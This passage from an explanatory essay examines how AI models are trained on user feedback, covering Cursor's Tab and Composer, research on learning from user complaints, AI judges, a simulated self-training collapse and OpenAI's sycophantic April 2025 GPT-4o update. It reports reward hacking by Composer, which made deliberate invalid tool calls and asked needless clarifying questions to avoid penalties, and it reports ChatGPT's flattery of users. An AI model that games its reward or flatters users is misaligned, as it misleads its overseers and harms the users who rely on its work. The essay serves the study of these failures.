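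The same method works for any threshold *t*, with a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Choosing the threshold means deciding how much distraction to accept in exchange for a useful suggestion. At 25%, one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones. Tab's real reward is more complicated because it also accounts for a suggestion's length and the possibility of moving the programmer elsewhere in the code.

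### Why the data must come from the current model

Engineers call the model's way of choosing actions its policy. To improve it, Cursor uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *J*(θ) for the average reward it receives with them. The state *s* is the programmer's current code, and the action *a* is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model chooses that action in that state, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the resulting reward. ∇ gives the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest, and E means an average over many cases.

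The software calculates which change to the weights would make each suggestion in the log more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. An accepted suggestion therefore pushes the weights towards making similar suggestions, and a rejected one pushes them away a third as strongly. Without the logarithm, a common suggestion would get a bigger push than a rare one just because it appears in the log more often. Silence has a reward of zero, so it gives no push, but it becomes more likely as rejected suggestions become less likely.

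The average has to be over actions the current model chooses. Suppose Tab keeps offering to add a comment above every function, programmers reject these offers, and an update makes them rare. The old log still contains many rejected comments but few examples of what Tab now suggests instead. Further training on that log would keep correcting a habit the model has mostly lost and would miss its new mistakes.

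Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users before calculating the next change. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting enough reactions to it took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, as the wording implies, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, while rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. On that reading, programmers got roughly as much help as before with fewer interruptions, which is what the reward was designed to achieve. The figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better.

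This data has the same kind of gap as lending data. When Tab makes no suggestion, nobody finds out whether the programmer would have welcomed one. If Tab stopped making suggestions in a rarely used programming language, it would collect little evidence that it should start again. Policy gradient methods include some randomness, so an occasional suggestion might still appear, but the model would correct itself slowly. Cursor did not break down its results by language or type of user.

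An outside team rebuilt the method soon afterwards. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), a modified editor reports a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes some other edit. But the team didn't have enough users to train on, so it had another AI model score the suggestions from 0 to 10. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, higher than the score of a related model about twenty times its size. The training method can evidently raise a score, but the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the scores come from people.

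### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's Tab model completes an edit that a programmer has already begun, while its Composer model carries out written requests by reading files, changing code and running commands. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, but users are harder to simulate than computers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company added training on real users' reactions.

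Each cycle starts with the editor recording how people respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from these interactions into rewards, then calculates a change to all the model's weights. The company tests the updated model to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse at anything. One of the tests is CursorBench, which Cursor describes as a collection of ambiguous tasks from real sessions, each involving several files. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

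Cursor measured the effect on a version called Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, giving some users the new version and comparing their behaviour with that of the others.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small. If users had previously sent 1,000 dissatisfied messages, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave about 969. Small gains could add up over many cycles, but Cursor did not say how many cycles the comparison covered, how many users took part or how large the margins of error were. Cursor reported these figures itself, as it did those for Tab. Edits also count towards Composer's reward, so the first result may partly reflect training to increase that measure.

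This loop is much faster than the seven steps from a complaint to a reply because software does nearly all the work. No employee has to read a complaint before the model changes, so Composer can learn something that nobody at Cursor knows.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor found that Composer had learned behaviors that kept its reward from falling but did not help users. This is called reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

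The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. If a call was invalid, perhaps because it named a tool that didn't exist, Cursor's software removed the whole example from the training data. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it received no penalty for failing them.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. An honest attempt then averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, while a broken call scores 0, so training makes honest attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. Cursor calls the broken calls deliberate, but this process would produce them without any planning by the model. The company fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. It did not explain how it had noticed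 them.

The second case was harder to recognise because the behaviour, asking clarifying questions, is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could lose points for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. It began to respond to risky requests with questions. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward eventually made asking another question score worse than attempting the task. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate of editing was stable, though it gave no details of the change.

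Both hacks resemble Tab showing no suggestion. Cursor intentionally set Tab's reward for showing nothing to zero, because an assistant sometimes should not interrupt. With Composer, Cursor accidentally created similar ways to avoid a penalty, and the model learned to use them.

### Whether a hack works as a bug report

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, since every part of the system that collects and scores the data can have a loophole. But they also think hacking will be harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users want their work done and will object. Each attempted hack therefore "essentially becomes a bug report" that the company can use to improve its training.

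The two cases only partly support this. Neither hack lowered the reward, so the reward could not have revealed either one. Cursor detected the problem with the clarifying questions through its monitoring. The questions probably annoyed some users, and Cursor measures annoyed replies, but that was not enough to stop the behaviour from spreading until the company stepped in.

Monitoring has also exposed hacks where no users were involved. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, and Cursor's monitoring tools detected the hack. Live use adds a second source of evidence, because users react to faults they notice.

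But users don't notice every fault. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker guess passwords without limit. The programmer tries the page, finds that it works and keeps the code. Cursor records that the edit stayed and the user didn't complain. When the March post appeared, Composer typically got its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a break-in might happen months later. The people whose accounts were stolen would be affected persons, and they would probably never have used Cursor.

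A programmer who accepts unsafe code in good faith sends the same signal as one of Meta's gaslight trolls, since both mark bad content as good. Filtering by user won't help, because this programmer doesn't repeatedly give bad feedback and may be right about everything else. Somebody has to find out that the code is unsafe, for example through a security test or a later bug report, and add that fact to the data.

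Some faults please users. A model trained on their approval may learn to flatter them, as happened with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Other faults drive users away, and the operator then stops receiving their complaints.

Cursor's argument therefore holds where users notice the harm and react to it in a way the software records, and where somebody is watching a measure that reveals the cause. Jackson and colleagues include the condition that the reward "truly captures what users want", but that is in doubt once a model starts to hack the reward. With a five-hour cycle, a corrected reward can reach users the same day, but a hack that the tests don't cover can also go through several releases before anyone looks.

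### What Cursor has added since

Automatic training changes a model's weights, but some faults have other causes. Cognition, the company behind the rival editor Windsurf, found one while developing a model that looks for bugs. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing SWE-Check* that staff who tried the model complained about false alarms. It kept reporting bugs that it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. The developers realised that it had no efficient tool for doing so, built one and retrained the model with it. The reward had given equal weight to finding real bugs and avoiding false ones, and after other complaints about false alarms, the developers gave more weight to avoiding them. This loop is much slower than Cursor's, but testers could explain what was wrong, and developers could decide that the model needed a new tool.

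Cursor also has a slower loop of this kind, which its engineer Lee Robinson described in a 2026 talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). Users rate responses and write comments, which Cursor sorts by the weakness they reveal, and its engineers report faults they find in their daily work. Cursor uses this feedback, along with A/B test results, to write new tests and harder training tasks. Some of the tests cover when a model should ask for clarification and when it should trust a user who has already confirmed a decision. The second hack had distorted this same judgement, so a test for it could catch a similar fault before release.

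Composer 2.5 introduced a more precise way to correct mistakes. A long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which of them went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, recovers and finishes the job, the error barely affects the score. During training, Cursor now inserts a short hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to match the better probabilities it produces with the hint when the hint is absent. The hints come from Cursor's training process, not from users. Users' written corrections raise further problems, which the next section covers.

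Cursor's users have also become a source of data for larger models. The company announced a training partnership with SpaceX in April 2026. In July the two introduced Grok 4.5, and Cursor said the model's training data included trillions of tokens from real interactions between developers and AI agents. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to Moon's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026).

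By November 2026 Cursor was offering a successor, Grok 4.7, and Composer 2.5 was still in service. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* says that the new model's reinforcement learning concentrated on problems that take many hours. Neither model's announcement mentions the five-hour cycle. In March, Jackson and colleagues had expected longer tasks to change the feedback. Users would react less often, but they would be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. The method needs large batches of reactions because each one is so noisy. A model that works for hours before anyone checks it will therefore take longer to correct, unless the better judgements make up for the smaller number.

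## Experiments on whether models can learn from what users tell them

When a programmer rejects a suggestion from Cursor, the operator learns that something was wrong but not what. Chatbot users often explain the problem in messages like "that's the wrong year" or "I asked for a table", which the operator can keep. Because so few users press rating buttons, these messages may be an operator's best source of detailed feedback. Researchers disagree about whether training on them improves a model.

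*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the content of users' complaints helped models on short questions but not on long, complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that such feedback improves models, but that the AI judges researchers use to measure the results fail to detect the improvement.

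### Finding feedback in old conversations

Both experiments build on a method from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), which sorts users' remarks into five kinds: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error and corrects it, points out an error without correcting it, asks for clarification, or approves. One of the researchers read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models, and found 101 such remarks in 77 of them. Only nine expressed approval, perhaps because users have less to gain from thanking a chatbot than from correcting it.

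A language model then searched the whole collection and returned 173,859 examples of feedback. It was not very accurate. In the conversations the researcher had read, it marked 134 passages as feedback, of which 58 were right, and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Some of its mistakes were debatable, such as a follow-up question that might imply the answer was incomplete.

The team trained three models on answers that users had approved of. A human rater preferred the trained models' answers to the originals' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. Two automatic scorers gave much less favorable results for the two smaller models, and one of them rated the trained versions higher in only 31% and 38% of comparisons. Almost any decent chat data might have helped the original models, because they had never learned to hold a conversation.

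### Complaints that helped on short questions

Liu and colleagues used LMSYS and a second collection, WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. They labelled the user messages in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the later messages contained feedback. They concentrated on complaints because many of the LMSYS requests that led to praise were attempts to get round a model's safety rules, and the users were encouraging the model to continue.

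They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new answers to each request that had drawn a complaint. It wrote one from the request alone and the other from the request, the old answer and the complaint. A reward model, a program trained to predict which answer people would prefer, then compared the two. On LMSYS, the answer based on the complaint won 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint.

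Next, the researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of each type. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to the 80 short two-part questions in MT-Bench and to 500 longer, more detailed questions from WildBench.

| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, answers from scratch | MT-Bench, answers using complaints | WildBench, answers from scratch | WildBench, answers using complaints |
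|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

The complaints raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four comparisons and lowered the WildBench score in all four. Vicuna scored 26.0 on WildBench before any training and lower after learning from the complaints, even though a stronger model had written the answers.

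One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow the stated ones less closely. If a user asks for a chart and then complains that the vertical axis has no label, the training example pairs the original request, which didn't mention labels, with a chart that has them. This is useful training because most charts need labels. But if the user had complained that the chart wasn't green, the model would learn to make green charts for people who never asked for them.

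### Repairing answers with and without feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can make use of a comment at all, so they left out training and only had models revise answers. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, maths and logic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash inserted an error into each answer in four different ways, which produced 2,000 spoiled answers:

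- Reversing cause and effect, so that raising interest rates causes inflation and not the other way round.
- Removing a crucial detail, so that a command to delete inactive accounts deletes every account.
- Swapping a name, such as one programming library for another.
- Reversing the logic, so that a program installs only if the user is *not* an administrator.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual comment, like one a user might type, explaining how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised the answers with and without the comment. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 comments from real conversations.

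| Model and type of problem | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, inserted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Larger model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

For the smaller model on inserted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9%, but its detailed results for the four kinds of error average 49.2% and 80.8%. The comments clearly help in both sets of figures.

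Vague comments helped too, though less. The smaller model fixed 65.9% of the errors when the comment only named the problem, and 59.5% when it was little more than "wrong". Even the lower figure was about ten percentage points better than with no comment. A thumbs-down alone may therefore help a model that gets a second attempt.

### An AI judge that prefers the wrong answer

An operator usually has no list of inserted errors to check against. A common substitute is to ask an AI judge which of two answers is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and gave it the question and both revisions, but not the user's comment.

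Suppose a user asks how to clear inactive accounts from a database, and the chatbot gives a command that deletes every account. The user writes, "you forgot the condition, this deletes everyone". A revision made with that comment restores the condition, while one made without it adds headings and a friendlier introduction but still deletes every account. A judge that doesn't spot the missing condition will probably choose the second revision because it is tidier.

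In the real conversations, there were 215 cases in which the larger model fixed the problem only when it had the comment. The judge preferred the fixed answer in 73 (34%), preferred the unfixed one in 135, and called 7 a tie. For the smaller model, it preferred the fixed answer in 148 of 274 cases (54%). An operator relying on this judge would conclude that the comments had mostly made the larger model's answers worse in these cases, and might discard them, even though the model did not fix the problems without them.

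The judge can recognise the errors when the answers don't differ in other ways. When it compared an original answer with a copy that had errors added, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It is less reliable when the answers also differ in style. Models that revised without a comment made more changes to tone and layout, while comments led them to change more of the content.

Shared blind spots seem to be another cause. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge the smaller model's revisions. It chose the fixed answer in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the error on its own, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed the comment. A model that can't find an error unaided is also more likely to miss another model's correction of it.

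Adding a second judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another type of automated judge and finds that the judges' errors coincide, even when the judges come from different companies. The direction of the errors also matters. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, 60 to 65% of the best three judges' mistakes were wrong answers they accepted.

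### How far the evidence goes

The 34% and 54% figures depend on knowing which revisions fixed the problem, which is uncertain for real conversations. An AI again made that judgment, this time with access to the user's comment. When people checked a sample of these verdicts, agreement was good for the inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poor for the real conversations (0.24).

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the rate expected by chance, then

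κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

If a person and an AI each said "fixed" 80% of the time, they would agree in 68% of cases even if they decided at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A kappa of 0.24 would then mean that they agreed in about 76% of cases, and a kappa of 0.81 would mean about 94%. So the judge may have been right to prefer the other answer in some of the 215 real cases. The check also counts a revision as fixed if it does what the user asked, even if the user was mistaken.

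The tests with inserted errors give firmer figures. In these, the judge chose the fixed answer in 54.6% of 205 cases for the larger model and about 81% of 574 cases for the smaller one, so it was right more often than wrong but still missed many corrections. In a smaller trial with a third model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the judge was right 95.2% of the time. The problem therefore seems most serious when the judge is not much more capable than the model it is judging.

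The experiment did not change any model's weights, which is its biggest gap. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the same pattern in training but did not test it. Their argument still casts doubt on part of the earlier result, because the 19% win rate came from the same reward model that had disagreed with the human rater in 2024, and that model was not given the complaint. The fall in WildBench scores is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4 scored both WildBench and MT-Bench, and most MT-Bench scores rose. A judge's bias could still affect long answers more, but neither team checked this.

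### Corrections for everyone and wishes of one user

Some comments should not change the model for everyone. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for pasta may want cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini decide whether each real comment would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. Gemini judged 47.9% of the comments to be general, and the team used only those. A human reviewer checked a sample of Gemini's decisions and agreed with 86.1% of them.

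One message can contain both kinds of comment. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) first splits each message into separate points, then compares each point with the original request. Let *V* be the set of fully valid answers to the request, and *V*<sub>c</sub> the subset that also satisfies point *c*.

- If *V*<sub>c</sub> = *V*, every valid answer has to satisfy the point. They call this a Fix.
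- If *V*<sub>c</sub> is smaller than *V* but not empty, the point is an optional refinement, which they call a Spec.
- If the point is unclear, conflicts with the request or asks for something else, it is a Null, and the model learns nothing from it.

Suppose the user replies to the pasta recipe, "You never say when to add the tomatoes. Make it vegan. And what's a good film for tonight?" The complaint about the tomatoes is a Fix, the request for a vegan version is a Spec, and the question about a film is a Null.

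The method trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model that otherwise stays the same. One adapter learns the Fixes and applies them to every answer. The other learns from the Specs, and it reads the request and the draft answer, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a small change. It acts only on cues in that text, so a request that mentions a vegan guest might prompt a change, but a plain request for pasta should not. This keeps one person's preferences out of other users' answers, but the method doesn't store which users are vegan.

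To learn the Fixes, Li and colleagues adapted a technique from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. It resembles the hints in Cursor's Composer 2.5, except that the hint is the user's next message. The software calculates how likely the model is to produce each word of its old answer with and without that message in view, and uses the difference as the training signal:

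signal = log(*p*<sub>with</sub> / *p*<sub>without</sub>)

In the paper's example, a user asks for a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the word "water" from 50% to 5%, the signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. If the user's next message is about something else, the probability stays nearly the same and training hardly changes the model.

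Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real conversations, without sorting the comments into types, and reported mostly modest gains. Qwen3-8B rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers. A smaller model got worse at hard maths and coding questions. When Li and colleagues ran the same technique on a different selection of real conversations, Qwen3-8B got worse on all three of these tests:

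| Training of Qwen3-8B | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| On whole messages | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| On sorted comments, with both adapters | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

The two teams used different data and settings, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. But the IFEval gain is useful evidence in the dispute because ordinary software scores that test, so an AI judge's bias toward polished answers can't affect it. Sorting Fixes from Specs also seems to matter, since the IFEval score dropped from 86.4 to 82.9 when the researchers sent both through the adapter that applies to every answer.

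In the real conversations, about 19% of the points were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Nulls. The model that is learning also sorts the points, so it can mislabel a correction it fails to interpret. An independent AI's labels matched 83 to 85% of the model's labels on real data. The independent AI also rated 50.4% of real users' first comments as fully usable, compared with 97.0% of simulated users' comments, which suggests that experiments with simulated users make learning look easier than it is.

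An operator could also train a separate version of a model for each user. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a model adapted to simulated users with fixed tastes within about 50 exchanges. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains for individual users from real conversations, though it used a fixed set of old data. A user could gradually train their own version to break its safety rules, because the training signal does not distinguish harmless preferences from harmful ones.

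### A small model that trains every night

An operator that keeps training on feedback will train each version of its model on reactions to the previous one, so small mistakes could build up. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this in 127 runs, each covering two weeks to a year. In most of them, a very small language model (600 million parameters) did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store. Each night, the software trained the model on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. An exam on 50 other tasks gave it a score out of 100.

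With a judge that had access to the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the average reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Letting the model read the customer's reaction as well did not prevent the decline. In five runs that lasted a year, the average peaked at 52 in the first week and ended at 5.

Kongsilp then gave the decision to a separate judge model, which read only the request and the customer's reaction and stayed fixed during a run. One version scored politeness as approval. In one case, a customer wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the shopping model bought nothing. The customer wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this reaction its top score, so the shopping model trained on the failed attempt that night. Three of the five runs with this judge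 dropped to between 0 and 3 after one night of training on such failures and never recovered.

A stricter version first checked each reaction for a clear verdict on the result and ignored reactions without one. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%. After 14 days, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

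By day 60, however, the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. The strict judge accepted only about two lessons a day, while the judge that knew the outcome accepted about 20. The runs may have declined because they had too few lessons, but in an earlier experiment, runs with even fewer kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp has not yet tried limiting the judge that knows the outcome to two lessons a day, which would help settle the question.

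Training on a failed attempt was especially damaging on the first night. Of the 20 two-week results with a separate judge, seven came from runs that had done so that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and that run had never accepted a lesson. Across 97 runs with various judges, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has stopped working can only produce failures.

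Even a judge that interprets users' reactions perfectly can't use them to detect failures the users didn't notice. In a customer-service simulation, the customers could not see the database where the agent was supposed to make changes. They were in the same position as a programmer who keeps an insecure login page because it seems to work. One customer asked to cancel all their flights and thanked the agent warmly, although it had not completed the task. Failures of this kind made up 80% of the conversations that the strict judge accepted. The share of exam tasks that a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

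Learning only from true successes had a drawback here too. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks, which were easier for the model. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on phone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Its overall score fell from 23% to 13%.

The experiments used small models and simulated customers, and in the store the models learned little beyond completing a purchase. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of exam tasks. After training with the true outcome as judge, it did so in 99%, but the products it bought matched the requests no better. A larger model might judge its own work more reliably and decline more slowly. Kongsilp suggests also learning from later events, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking. These could reveal failures that a customer was too polite to mention or had not yet noticed,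 but the feedback would be delayed.

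## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In Kongsilp's simulation, a few polite customers were enough to ruin a shopping model. OpenAI had a related problem with real people in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them far too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It had trained the model on feedback from users and tested the result on more users, who liked it.

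### From strange emails to a rollback

In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had introduced in May 2024 and updated several times. Users' preferences already played a large part in its training. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that relying on this feedback had sharply raised daily use. According to a longer text of their Wall Street Journal story, reposted by Low (2025) as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed someone two answers millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals scored hardly any better on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models. Some employees warned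 that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that Altman asked colleagues to look into it (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI did not know how common such conversations were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

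Meanwhile, engineers preparing the next update built many candidates and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety with some users. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Then Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and concluded that it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in exaggerated language, but OpenAI released it anyway.

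OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Complaints started immediately. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

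### How a new reward signal can reverse a ranking

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), describes the training in more detail.

The score that each answer receives during reinforcement learning combines several reward signals. They cover such things as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, so in the simplest form the total is

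*R* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*r*<sub>n</sub>

where *r*<sub>1</sub> is the answer's score on one signal and *w*<sub>1</sub> is that signal's weight.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish the signals' weights or explain what the primary signal measures, so the following numbers are invented.

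Suppose someone asks about the cereal cafe. An honest answer says that few people would pay for soggy cereal, and a flattering one calls the idea bold and original. The primary signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal, which predicts how users would rate each answer, gives the honest one 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the weights add up to 100%, the totals are:

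| Weight of thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

With 40% of the weight on the thumbs signal, the honest answer gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. The ranking reverses once the thumbs signal has more than 37.5% of the weight. The honest answer's lead on the primary signal is unchanged, but that signal now counts for less of the total. Training repeats this comparison over many prompts, so even a small advantage for flattery can change the model's behaviour.

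Two changes that each seem harmless when tested alone can also make a model flattering when combined. Suppose engineers test the thumbs signal at a weight of 20% and the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one. A second team gets the same result with another new signal, also weighted at 20%, that rewards flattery just as strongly. With both signals in the reward, the primary signal's weight falls to 60% and the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, and it said that each change in the April update "had looked beneficial individually". Besides the thumbs signal, the update included changes to how the model used memory and more recent data.

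According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the employees who examined HH after the rollback concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the thumbs signal alone, so how much that signal contributed is uncertain. Earlier versions of GPT-4o were also sycophantic, which suggests that the side-by-side comparisons had already been making the model more so. In either case, the result resembles the reward hacking that Cursor found in its coding assistant, except that here the people who were expected to object to the behaviour liked it.

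### Why the tests did not stop the release

In both training and testing, OpenAI treated users' approval as a measure of how much the model benefited them. Thumbs ratings helped shape HH, and OpenAI then compared the candidates in A/B tests using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to win approval should do well in a test of approval whether or not its advice is any good, so such a test will not reveal whether approval is a misleading measure.

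None of the other tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy either, although its Model Spec already prohibited flattering users, as Fortune pointed out at the time. Anthropic, the competitor that makes Claude, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with harm by malicious users.

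Even so, OpenAI had evidence against HH, and overruling it was a separate mistake. Managers chose good figures over the unease of experienced testers, and OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call". Argyris had described a similar divide between people close to the work and managers who rely on figures.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. They may have been describing different people, or the difference between an odd tone and sycophancy may have been unclear at the time. Both accounts agree that testers noticed something wrong before the release. A sycophancy test could have measured the problem, but someone would still have had to give the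 result more weight than a rise in daily use.

It is less obvious why the public objected to a model that the A/B testers had liked. OpenAI's first account suggests that short-term feedback misses how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Users may enjoy a compliment at first but find it irritating by the tenth time. After the release, people could also compare the responses they got. A user who is told that an idea is brilliant may believe it until strangers post screenshots of the same praise for worse ideas. No published study has tested either explanation.

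### Research on approval and harm

Later research supports the view that people can prefer answers that do them no good. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do or one that was not sycophantic.

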